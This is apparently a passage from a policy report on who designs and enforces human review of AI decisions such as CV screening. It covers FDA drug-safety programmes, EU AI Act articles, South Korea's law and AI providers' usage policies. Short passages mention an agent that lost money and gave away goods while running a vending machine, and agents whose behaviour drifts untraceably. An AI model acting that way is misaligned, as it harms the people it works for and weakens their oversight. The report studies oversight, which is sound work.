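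Hoque and colleagues found no fall in blood clots or deaths after either measure, but this is not strong evidence that the measures failed. In earlier trials, 7.5% of patients on these drugs had clots, compared with 4.9% of others, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. If about 31% of patients stopped receiving the drugs, the clot rate across all patients would fall by only about 0.8 percentage points (0.31 × 2.6), and other changes in cancer care could easily hide a fall that small.

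Veterans' doctors also earn nothing extra by giving these drugs, whereas many private practices do, so the consent rule might have had more effect elsewhere. The FDA ended the programme in 2017, citing evidence that doctors were using the drugs appropriately.

### Why the FDA ended the clozapine programme

The schizophrenia drug clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Regular blood tests can detect it early, and clozapine's REMS required doctors to report the results before pharmacies dispensed the drug. *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS* (Kuntz, 2025) reports that the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in February 2025 and that the programme formally closed that June.

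Withholding clozapine is more dangerous than withholding an acne treatment. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine* (2025) describes "life-threatening treatment interruptions" under the programme. A missing blood result could therefore put a patient at risk even when their blood was normal.

The FDA concluded that the label and a new patient guide were enough to manage the remaining risk. It expected the change to improve access and reduce the burden on the health system. It still recommends the same schedule of blood tests, but a pharmacy can now dispense clozapine without knowing the result. ASCP, a professional society for psychopharmacology, notes that doctors can now make these decisions based on each patient's welfare.

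A similar trade-off could arise with AI. A day's delay in rejecting a job applicant does little harm, but a day's delay in paying a benefit might leave someone without food. A model provider that required the same review for both would have no good way to see this difference, but the deployers would notice it quickly.

Returning the job to doctors is also risky, because in the studies of drug warnings, doctors followed advice about repeated monitoring least well. They may do better with clozapine, because its prescribers have spent years making the blood tests part of their routine. But doctors no longer have to report the results to a central programme, so it will be harder to tell whether they keep testing.

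## The EU AI Act: oversight measures built in or passed on

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Unlike the FDA, which orders safety programmes one drug at a time, the Act sets rules for whole categories of AI system. It makes one company responsible for designing a system's human oversight before it goes on sale. Most of the Act's requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example.

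Under the Act, the "provider" of a high-risk system is the company that develops it and either sells it or puts it into use under its own name. In the recruitment example, the provider is the vendor that built the application, and the deployer is the employer. The company that trained the underlying language model has a separate, shorter list of duties because it provides a "general-purpose AI model". If it also sold a hiring tool, it would have both sets of duties.

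The Act already specifies much of what providers and deployers must each do, but its high-risk rules will not apply to hiring software until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure whether they comply.

### What the application builder has to design

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The builder must provide for this through one or both of the following:

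- measures that it builds into the system before sale, when that is technically feasible;
- measures that it identifies before sale and that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out.

A recruitment vendor could, for example, stop recruiters from rejecting a risky type of CV until they have opened it, or tell employers to have a second recruiter check a sample of rejections. In both cases the vendor has to identify the measure. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the Act, also gives the vendor this task. Under the Act, then, the application builder designs the oversight, and the deployer may have to carry out part of the design. CoSAI's responsibility tables give a less direct answer.

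Article 14 does not rank the two kinds of measure, so a vendor that finds software changes expensive may be tempted to rely mostly on instructions in the manual. It cannot rely on the manual alone, because the article also requires suitable interface tools. The system must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for a recruiter |
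|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which kinds of CV it misreads; notice a sudden jump in rejections |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Judge some CVs before seeing the AI's mark |
| Interpret the output correctly | Tell "fails the criterion" from "the CV doesn't mention it" |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Advance an applicant whom the AI marked down |
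| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Pause screening for one job |

The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that only inform or advise, so it covers a risk that CoSAI's autonomy levels miss.

Article 14 requires that people be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI output, but awareness may not be enough. In the CV experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants moved towards the AI's advice even though they distrusted it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and does not explicitly require anyone to measure the share they catch.

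The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in camera footage by their face. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. In hiring, by contrast, the vendor decides how many people should review a rejection.

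### What the manual must contain, and who must follow it

In the European Commission's text, *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures the vendor has chosen, the system's intended purpose and its expected accuracy. The instructions must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. If the vendor knows that its software misjudges applicants with career breaks, an employer should be able to learn this from the instructions.

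The instructions have to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". A vendor that fears a fine will probably favor completeness over concision, as drug companies that fear lawsuits may do with their labels.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* contains the employer's side of the arrangement. The employer must:

- use the system according to the instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
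- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and tell the vendor about relevant problems;
- suspend use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, as the Act defines that term, even when people follow the instructions, and tell the vendor and the authorities;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The deployer must also tell applicants that it is using the system. The requirement to give overseers "support" could matter a good deal in practice, since the Polish employment advisers who were formally allowed to override an algorithm had very little support.

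These rules cover all five jobs in oversight design to some extent. They are weakest on measuring whether reviewers catch errors. An employer might reasonably treat this as part of monitoring, but could also leave it out if the vendor's instructions don't mention it.

### The model provider's shorter list

The company that trained the model may know most about how it fails, but it has no duty under Article 14 just because a vendor built a hiring tool on the model. Its main duty to the vendor comes from *Article 53*, which requires it to give companies that plan to build on its model enough documentation for them to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own obligations.

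*Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and some information about its training data. The list has no entry for failure modes, error rates or human oversight, so a provider could complete every item without mentioning that its model favours CVs that the model itself wrote.

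A vendor could reply that a model's preference for its own writing is a "limitation", and that Article 53 requires a good understanding of limitations regardless of what the annex lists. This is probably the better reading. But the article also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and a model provider reluctant to disclose this preference could cite those protections.

Regulators can get more information from the model provider than vendors can. The provider must record its testing process and evaluation results, and hand them over if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority asks. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out that the regulators' list includes everything on the vendor's list and more. They add that the EU's voluntary code of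 practice for general-purpose models encourages companies to record known limitations, but largely keeps the same division over who may see what.

The makers of free, open-source models do not have to supply this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". A vendor that builds on an open model may therefore receive less documentation, but it can examine the model itself, including the internal activations that Wang used to find suspect answers.

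The European Commission's text of *Article 25* gives the vendor of a high-risk system a second way to get information. The vendor and the companies that supply the system's parts must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Since July 2026 the text has explicitly listed AI models among those parts. A vendor could make what seems a strong argument that it needs to know the model's failure modes to write the instructions Article 13 requires.

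How far this duty reaches is unsettled. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers two ways of sharing information. Each supplier could deal directly with the builder of the high-risk system, which is closer to the wording of the article, or each company could deal only with its own direct supplier, who would ask the next one. Schnurr prefers the second option, because a vendor may buy a model through a cloud service and have no contract with the company that trained it. The drawback is that a question about a failure mode then has to pass through a company with little interest in the answer.

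Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers whose contract with the builder concerns the high-risk system. If a vendor like Pinpoint uses a model on standard terms, it isn't obvious that the contract "concerns" a particular hiring product. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project that produced his paper, though he alone is responsible for its views. A narrow reading would suit such companies, but he has a fair point that a broad one could overwhelm suppliers with speculative requests.

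Under his proposed test for a reasonable request, the builder could ask more about an input the more it shapes the system's risks. This would help the recruitment vendor, because a language model that scores every CV shapes those risks more than almost anything else.

Schnurr suggests that suppliers could report very sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the builder. This might work for security weaknesses or the sources of training data. It would work badly for failure modes, because recruiters would not receive the warning and so could not use it when choosing which CVs to open.

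### One bias, article by article

Suppose again that the model provider discovers its model's preference for its own writing. The warning would have to travel as follows.

1. **Article 53.** The model provider describes the bias in its documentation. The minimum list does not mention failure modes, so the warning may go no further than this.
2. **Article 25.** The vendor and the model provider agree in writing what else the vendor will receive, such as the test results or a chance to run its own tests.
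3. **Article 14.** The vendor decides what to do about the bias. It might move affected CVs to the front of the review queue, or identify a check for employers to run.
4. **Article 13.** The vendor explains the bias and the oversight measure in its instructions.
5. **Article 26.** The employer trains its recruiters, gives them time for the check and monitors the results.

CoSAI's tables don't explicitly give anyone the task of turning a documented failure into something a reviewer sees. The Act fills much of this gap by assigning the task to the vendor in the third step, but the task depends on what the vendor learned in the first two steps.

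Article 26 also requires the employer to report problems to the vendor, for example if recruiters notice that the software favors suspiciously polished CVs. The article does not mention the model provider, which may be the only company able to fix the cause.

Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build hiring software on someone else's language model. Their toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 questions, including which information and interpretability tools help recruiters interpret the system's output, and whether outside systems could cause errors in the hiring software, for instance if a model provider's update shifts the scores.

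The model provider's model card is one suggested piece of evidence for several questions. A vendor using an open model could add its own analysis, for example of which features of a CV influenced the score. A vendor using a closed model can still vary the CVs and see how the scores change, but has to rely more on the provider's claims.

The toolkit would probably make gaps in a vendor's knowledge easier to spot. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested it with users, so there is no evidence on whether it improves recruiters' decisions. A company could also fully answer the question about interpretability tools without knowing whether recruiters who use them catch more errors.

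### If the employer builds the tool itself

A bank might build its own screening tool on a language model for its recruiters instead of buying one from a vendor. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, so the bank would be both application builder and deployer. It would have to identify the oversight measures, build some of them in, write the instructions and follow them.

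This lets the people who design the review queue sit beside the recruiters who use it, count how often the recruiters catch planted errors, and change the screen the following week. But the bank sees only its own applicants, while a vendor can compare results across many employers. The bank also knows no more about the model than a vendor would, because the model provider must give both the same documentation.

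The bank might also fine-tune the model, training it further on its own data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a general-purpose model take on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

An employer can become a provider with far less effort. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties in any of three situations:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
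- it substantially modifies such a system;
- it changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a manager at a small firm with no screening software pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for a ranking. Schnurr thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would likely count as a change of purpose. The firm would then have to design its own oversight measures, though it probably wouldn't realise this.

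In this situation, the chatbot company has a clearer duty to disclose than the model provider ordinarily has. The July 2026 amendments to Article 25 require the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", where relevant to compliance, and to give it targeted access for testing. But the chatbot company has neither duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms could therefore leave the small firm with all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

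The exception is defensible, because a company that never offered its chatbot for hiring shouldn't have to support every customer who ignores the terms. But the result is odd. The Act explicitly requires disclosure of failure modes only for a repurposed system, while a vendor that openly builds on a model has to negotiate for the same information.

### How much can a vendor leave to the employer?

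A vendor may choose oversight measures for the employer to carry out. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, and the employer must follow the instructions. Together, these rules seem to let a vendor prescribe expensive oversight and leave the employer to perform it.

If the vendor's manual tells employers to have two recruiters independently review every rejection, an employer that rejects 9,000 of 10,000 applicants would need 900 hours at three minutes per review (9,000 × 2 × 3 minutes). If the software instead flagged the 500 risky CVs for one careful review each, the employer would need 25 hours. The vendor would have to pay for the software change, while the instruction in the manual costs it almost nothing and protects it if something goes wrong.

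The employer has two replies. First, Article 14 lets the vendor pass on only measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", and 900 hours of duplicate reading may not be appropriate. Second, Article 26 preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the measures. This freedom probably lets the employer decide how to do the work, such as who reviews and when, but not whether to do it.

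On the most sensible reading, a vendor can require an employer to provide trained people, reasonable procedures and time, but not to build what the product lacks. If reviewers need to see the risky CVs first, that is interface design, which under the article should be part of the system itself. No court has tested this reading, because the duties do not apply yet.

The opposite problem may be more common in practice. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act reports that many dismiss their own obligations as "the vendor's job". Even a reasonable vendor manual could then have no effect, as happened with much of AWS's advice on IMDSv2.

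Whether anyone notices ineffective oversight will depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. With a checklist, an authority would check that the software has an override button and that recruiters attended a course. In an experiment, it could plant wrongly rejected CVs in the queue and count how many the recruiters reinstate.

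The Act's structure makes it easier to rely on checklists. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke its requirements for high-risk systems into 87 separate obligations. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, and most of the rest concerned processes and documents. Documents can be useful, but an inspector can confirm that they exist without observing how people oversee the system in practice, such as when they review CVs.

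### Does Article 14 fit agents?

AI recruitment agents can screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies such agents as high-risk, so Article 14 will cover them. The dispute is over whether anyone can meaningfully comply with it.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act's approach is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company has a distinct role. They use the example of an Anthropic experiment in which the AI model Claude ran an office vending machine. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The problem in such a run is a long series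 of decisions, many of which might look acceptable to someone reviewing them one at a time.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept much of this diagnosis but argue that a solution can meet the Act's requirement for human oversight. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher. If she approved every action, she would gain little from the agent, and if she only looked at weekly totals, she would miss an email that revealed a confidential result. They propose that she set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance, then inspect what the agent did and revise the rules.

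In recruitment, an employer could forbid the agent to send any rejection without a recruiter's approval, let it schedule interviews freely, and have it stop when it encounters a qualification it does not recognise. This seems compatible with Article 14, which says that oversight measures should match a system's autonomy and context and does not require a person to approve each action. It is harder to reconcile with the ability to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, because a recruiter can reverse a ranking but not a rejection that has already led an applicant to take another job.

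Baum and colleagues also propose that the person who delegates the work write the rules, whereas the Act requires the application builder to identify the oversight measures before sale. A vendor could satisfy both by supplying the controls, safe starting rules and a list of actions the agent must never take alone, and telling the employer to complete the rest. An employer who has never seen the agent fail would need considerable help doing so.

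Nannini and colleagues set a stricter limit, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If they are right, Article 14 fits some agents well enough but would keep others off the market. This seems reasonable for CV screening, because an employer loses little by using an agent with narrower powers.

Agents also make agreements between suppliers harder to arrange. Schnurr notes that an agent may connect to a search engine or another web service only while it is running. The service's owner may not know that the service has become part of a hiring system, and the vendor can hardly sign a written agreement with every website its agent might consult.

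### Does the overseer become the person to blame?

An employer that names a recruiter to oversee a system also identifies someone to blame. The recruiter may have had 14 seconds to make a decision, no knowledge of the model's bias and a screen that gave no sign of it. Critics of human oversight worry that it protects companies by shifting blame for their products' consequences to the overseer.

The text of the Act gives this worry limited support. Articles 14 and 26 place duties on organisations, not on the individual recruiter. The vendor has to enable the recruiter to understand and override the system, and the employer has to supply training, authority and support. Oversight is also meant particularly for risks that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and data quality. A vendor that skipped those requirements could not properly rely on the recruiter's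 oversight instead.

But the Act does not stop an employer from disciplining a recruiter, and liability law mostly determines who pays compensation. The logs could help either side, because they would record who approved a wrongful rejection and might also show that the same person had approved 200 others within the hour.

Baum and colleagues offer a principle that could help here. They argue that a person who delegates work to an agent should answer for the result even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. They mean a moral duty to explain and respond, not legal liability. They also separate failures in writing the rules, translating them for the agent, following them and inspecting the results, so that each kind can be traced to a different party.

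Under this principle, an investigation of a CV-screening error would start with the vendor that designed the queue and the employer that set the workload. A recruiter who ignored a clear warning would bear some responsibility. But a recruiter who never received the warning could not have taken precautions, and blaming them would not help the next recruiter see it.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

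The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that it postponed the high-risk obligations and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
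|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 14* gives the new dates for the oversight requirement. The duties in Article 53 already apply to new general-purpose models. So for the next year, the Act requires model providers to document their models for vendors but does not require vendors to use that documentation to create oversight measures.

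The delay was meant partly to give companies time to receive guidance, but much of it is still missing. In September 2025, *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned one set of guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and another on how the obligations apply along the value chain, the series of companies behind a system. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines and released a draft on 19 May, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball). *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the draft covers only classification.

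*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's list of promised documents, which includes guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and separate guidelines on substantial modification. Neither set appears to have come out by early December 2026. The Commission may also recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers and builders of high-risk systems, but Punzi and colleagues reported in November that it had not yet published any. A small vendor negotiating with a large model provider would probably benefit most from those terms, since it has little bargaining power.

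The technical standard on oversight also seems to be unfinished. The draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. According to Nannini and colleagues, it had not reached the public comment stage early in 2026, and the European standards bodies aimed to finish their work in the last quarter of the year. Schnitzer and colleagues still described the standards as work in progress in September. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman asked the Commission on 27 November to make the standards' development more transparent.

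This standard may affect oversight more than Article 14 does, because most companies will find it easier to follow a detailed standard than to argue from the law's general wording. It could require builders to test whether reviewers catch errors, or require only a manual and a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's large role in writing standards could weaken the rules for agents, and the same risk exists for simpler software.

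Employers may face stricter rules sooner in some countries. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, retains a clause that lets member states adopt or keep laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and encourage collective agreements with the same aim.

### South Korea puts the duty on suppliers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's rules for hiring software are due to apply. Article 34 requires "AI business operators" to arrange human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in hiring. They must also manage risks, explain results and protect users. The term "AI business operators" covers both companies that develop AI and companies that offer products or services built on it.

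The Korean law therefore gives developers and application builders the same list of requirements, whereas the EU requires documentation from the model provider and leaves the design of oversight to the application builder. It is less clear whether the maker of a general-purpose language model has to meet the Korean requirements when a vendor turns that model into a hiring tool.

An employer that uses a vendor's product for its own hiring is probably a "user" under the Korean law, which gives users no duty comparable to the one in Article 26. The vendor would have to arrange for recruiters to supervise the product, even though it does not employ them and cannot set their workload.

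## AI usage policies: human review required by contract

A model provider can require human review without waiting for a law. Its usage policy is a set of contract terms that forbid some uses of a model and attach conditions to others, and it applies to customers as soon as they start using the model. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all require a person to be involved in important decisions about jobs, housing and medical care. New versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies took effect in November 2026, about a year before the EU's rules for hiring software will apply.

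### What the three policies require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules. It lists 11 high-risk areas, including credit, housing, medical advice, public benefits and employment, which covers screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates. Before a customer acts on a recommendation from Anthropic's model, Claude, in one of these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The reviewer needs enough training or experience in the field to judge Claude's output, and a licence if the law requires one. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI was involved.

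OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are much shorter on this point. They forbid the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and give 12 examples of such areas, including employment. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions without human supervision if they materially harm people's rights in high-risk domains, which also include employment.

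| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Effective 12 November 2026 | Effective 20 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| What needs review | Recommendations about individuals in 11 areas | High-stakes automated actions in sensitive areas | Automated decisions that materially harm individual rights |
| Who must review | A qualified person who can change the output | A human; a licensed professional for tailored advice that requires a licence | A human |
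| What the reviewer must see | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Exceptions | Preparatory work; some favourable decisions; government contracts with their own terms | Partners that OpenAI approves case by case | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons; uses with much greater public benefit than harm |

The differences in wording could matter a good deal to a recruiter. Suppose she filters for the 300 applicants whom the software marked as failing the criteria, selects them all and clicks "reject" without opening a CV. Her employer could argue that it complied with OpenAI's and Google's policies because a person took the action. The argument is weaker under Anthropic's policy, because she can hardly have meaningfully reviewed the 300 recommendations. But Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully", and it sets no minimum time per case or share of errors that reviewers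 must catch.

Anthropic also exempts tasks that stop short of a recommendation, such as summarising documents, and tasks where the model applies a fixed rule without making a judgment about the individual. A vendor could therefore use Claude to summarise CVs without human review, but ranking them would require it. Many products will be harder to classify, because the same screening tool may check whether an applicant holds a driving licence, which looks like a fixed rule, and whether they have "strong leadership experience", which requires judgment.

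Another exemption lets customers act without review on four kinds of decision that wholly favour the person affected, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. This sensibly saves reviewers' time for cases where a mistake would hurt someone. Hiring isn't on the list, probably because advancing one candidate often disadvantages another.

An employer that uses Claude to screen 10,000 applicants therefore has to review all 10,000 recommendations. At three minutes each, this takes 500 hours, compared with 25 hours for reviewing only the 500 risky applications in the earlier example. The employer could spend more time on the risky applications, but the policy doesn't help it find them. Anthropic is better placed than almost anyone to know where Claude fails, yet its contract requires the same review for every recommendation in a high-risk area.

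### Stop buttons for machines, but no rules for review screens

Anthropic's policy is far more specific about equipment that Claude controls without human approval, such as vehicles, industrial machinery and medical devices. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment itself or from a controller independent of the model.

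These rules are a partial oversight design, since they specify what the person can do and what happens if the person is too slow. An equivalent rule for hiring might require recruiters to see the CV before they see Claude's recommendation, or to make a separate decision on each applicant. Anthropic may have left such rules out because a stop button works much the same way on most machines, whereas a screen that suits CV review would work badly for insurance claims. A few general requirements would still fit both, such as showing the reviewer the evidence behind each recommendation.

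Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, a help page for businesses, calls safety "a shared responsibility" and describes committed partners as a second line of defence. It recommends, but does not require, that a qualified professional review sensitive content before it reaches consumers, and it gives no further guidance on how that person should work.

### Who has to arrange the review?

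Anthropic's policy applies to developers, businesses, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and end users of products built on it. If a recruitment vendor builds on Claude, both the vendor and the employer using its product have to comply. But the policy doesn't divide the work between them, so CoSAI's rule that each activity have one accountable party would help.

The vendor may not have had this duty until recently. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the high-risk requirements in the version effective from September 2025 applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. A vendor that sold its screening results to employers could reasonably have concluded it was exempt. The new section on high-risk uses has no such limit and covers anyone who uses Claude to make one of the listed recommendations.

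Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but for this vendor the change looks more like a new obligation. The update also relaxed the rules for some businesses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, notes that automatically generated content for publication, which previously required human review, is no longer on the high-risk list.

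These changes took effect five weeks after Anthropic announced them, whereas the FDA's revision of iPLEDGE took almost three years to reach doctors and pharmacists. A provider can change a rule quickly by contract, but an employer that never reads the vendor's contract with Anthropic may not find out about the change.

### What a provider can see

To enforce a usage policy, a provider first has to detect violations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual approach, in which classifiers look for content that may violate the policy, human reviewers check that the classifiers work, and staff investigate unusual patterns in API traffic (the requests that customers' software sends to the model). Anthropic also has a team that monitors how people use Claude.

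This can work well when the forbidden thing is in the request or the reply. If somebody asks for help with a phishing email, the provider has the evidence on its own computers. A missing human review leaves much less evidence. Screening a CV involves roughly these steps:

1. The vendor's software sends the model a CV and the employer's criteria.
2. The model returns a mark for each criterion.
3. The vendor's software stores the marks.
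4. A recruiter reads the CV and makes a decision, or the software rejects the applicant automatically.

The model provider sees only the first two steps, the request and the reply. These can be identical whether a recruiter spends ten minutes on the CV or never opens it.

Some customers' usage will show that nobody reviews the AI's output. A customer might write in the system prompt that no person will check the result. An AI agent might score a CV and send the rejection email two seconds later, too quickly for anyone to have reviewed the decision. Most clues are weaker. A vendor that processes thousands of CVs overnight may have nobody checking the results, or its recruiters may check them in the morning.

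Suppose a provider has 1,000 hiring customers and 100 of them skip the review. Of those 100, 60% process CVs overnight, as do 40% of the other 900. If the provider investigates every customer that processes CVs overnight, it will open 420 cases, of which 60 involve a breach. That is one in seven, compared with one in ten if it picked customers at random. The numbers are invented, but any clue that is also common among compliant customers will lead the provider to investigate many of them.

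According to Rijo, Anthropic's previous policy let it suspend a customer if it learned of a violation, while the new one lets it act if it suspects one. The new policy also adds milder responses, including a warning. Acting on suspicion should help against fraudsters, who can do a lot of damage while a company gathers proof. It probably helps less with enforcing human review, because the traffic gives Anthropic little reason to suspect one customer that uses AI for hiring more than another. An unfairly suspected customer would need its own records to defend itself, and the policy doesn't require it to keep any.

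Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes a similar combination of automated systems and human review. Its examples of misuse include scams, privacy violations and attempts to get around safety protections. They don't include making decisions without human supervision, although Google's policy forbids this. The list is not exhaustive, but its examples are the kinds of misuse that traffic can reveal.

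### Checking customers before they start

A provider could also ask customers about their review process before giving them access. OpenAI used to be in a good position to do this. Its changelog shows that it set up an "App Review" process in March 2022. In October it stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an application, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications. It said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead.

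Reviewing every application would be slow and expensive because so many companies build on these models. But a provider could review only a few uses, such as hiring and credit, and ask deployers to describe the screen their human reviewers use and share the results of a test with planted errors. OpenAI already requires advance approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. Anthropic has verification programmes for customers who want adjusted safeguards for cybersecurity or life sciences work. Neither company's usage policy requires approval for hiring software.

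A vendor can describe a good process on a form and then not follow it. Advance approval would work better if vendors also sent the provider regular summaries of their logs showing, for example, how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch. None of the three policies calls for this information.

### The trouble with suspending an account

A provider that confirms a breach can seriously harm the customer's business. Anthropic can warn the customer or slow, suspend or end its access. OpenAI can withdraw access, and Google can restrict an account after repeated violations. OpenAI and Google both describe a way to appeal.

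In recruitment, though, the account usually belongs to the vendor. If 20 of a vendor's 500 employers skip the required review, suspending the account would also cut off the 480 that complied. iPLEDGE was more precise, because the drug's makers could block one patient's prescription when one record was missing. A model provider could do something similar only if the vendor's software reported each employer's reviews separately. The provider would also lose income by suspending a large customer, so it has a reason not to search thoroughly for breaches that traffic doesn't reveal.

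### What studies have measured

The best evidence on compliance comes from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a purpose and can share through OpenAI's GPT Store. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated way to test whether these assistants comply with OpenAI's usage policies. OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 58.7% did not comply. The violating assistants enabled academic fraud, formed inappropriate romantic relationships or gave out sensitive cybersecurity instructions. Some assistants were removed from the store because of the findings.

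The study tested rules about content, not human review. A researcher can test a content rule by asking an assistant to write a student's essay, but can't learn from the assistant whether a recruiter checks its work. The 58.7% figure also covers only the tested assistants, which may not be typical of the whole store.

The result is still discouraging for human review, because OpenAI was well placed to enforce these rules. It runs the model, hosts the store and can test any assistant whenever it likes. If many assistants broke rules that can be checked from their replies, compliance with a rule that a customer's staff must later review the output could easily be worse. But employers have their own reasons to review hiring decisions, such as the risk of a discrimination claim, whereas the maker of an essay-writing assistant may want to break OpenAI's rules.

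*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each company discloses. The average score was about 41. These are the results for three relevant groups of indicators.

| Company | Usage policy and its enforcement | Data on how people use the model | Impact: products, users and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
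| Anthropic | 100% | 60% | 29% |
| Google | 80% | 0% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Meta | 40% | 0% | 14% |
| Average of all 13 | 69% | 25% | 29% |

Companies are much more open about their rules than about how customers use their models. All 13 companies disclosed which uses they permit, restrict and prohibit. Only Anthropic received full marks for its usage policy, a score that required publishing enforcement statistics. Such statistics count the violations a company acted on, so they can't show how many it missed.

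The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well while enforcing its policy badly. It also has no indicator for whether customers carry out human review. Its "oversight mechanism" indicator concerns whether the developer has a body that reviews important issues before releasing a model.

Wan and colleagues report that IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, lack information from deployers about how much their models are used and for what, so they cannot disclose it. The index awards points to a company that admits such a gap and names the party with the information, so a company can score well on usage data while knowing little about how its models are used. This scoring rule may partly explain why IBM scored 80% on usage data and Writer 100%.

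No published study appears to measure whether customers carry out the human review that these policies require. Researchers could measure this reliably by submitting test applications and checking vendors' logs, if some vendors agreed to take part. Without vendors' help, researchers could still submit test applications and record when the rejections arrive. If an application submitted at three in the morning is rejected a minute later, a human probably didn't review it. But a vendor could defeat this test by delaying its rejection emails until office hours.

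### Models that anyone can download

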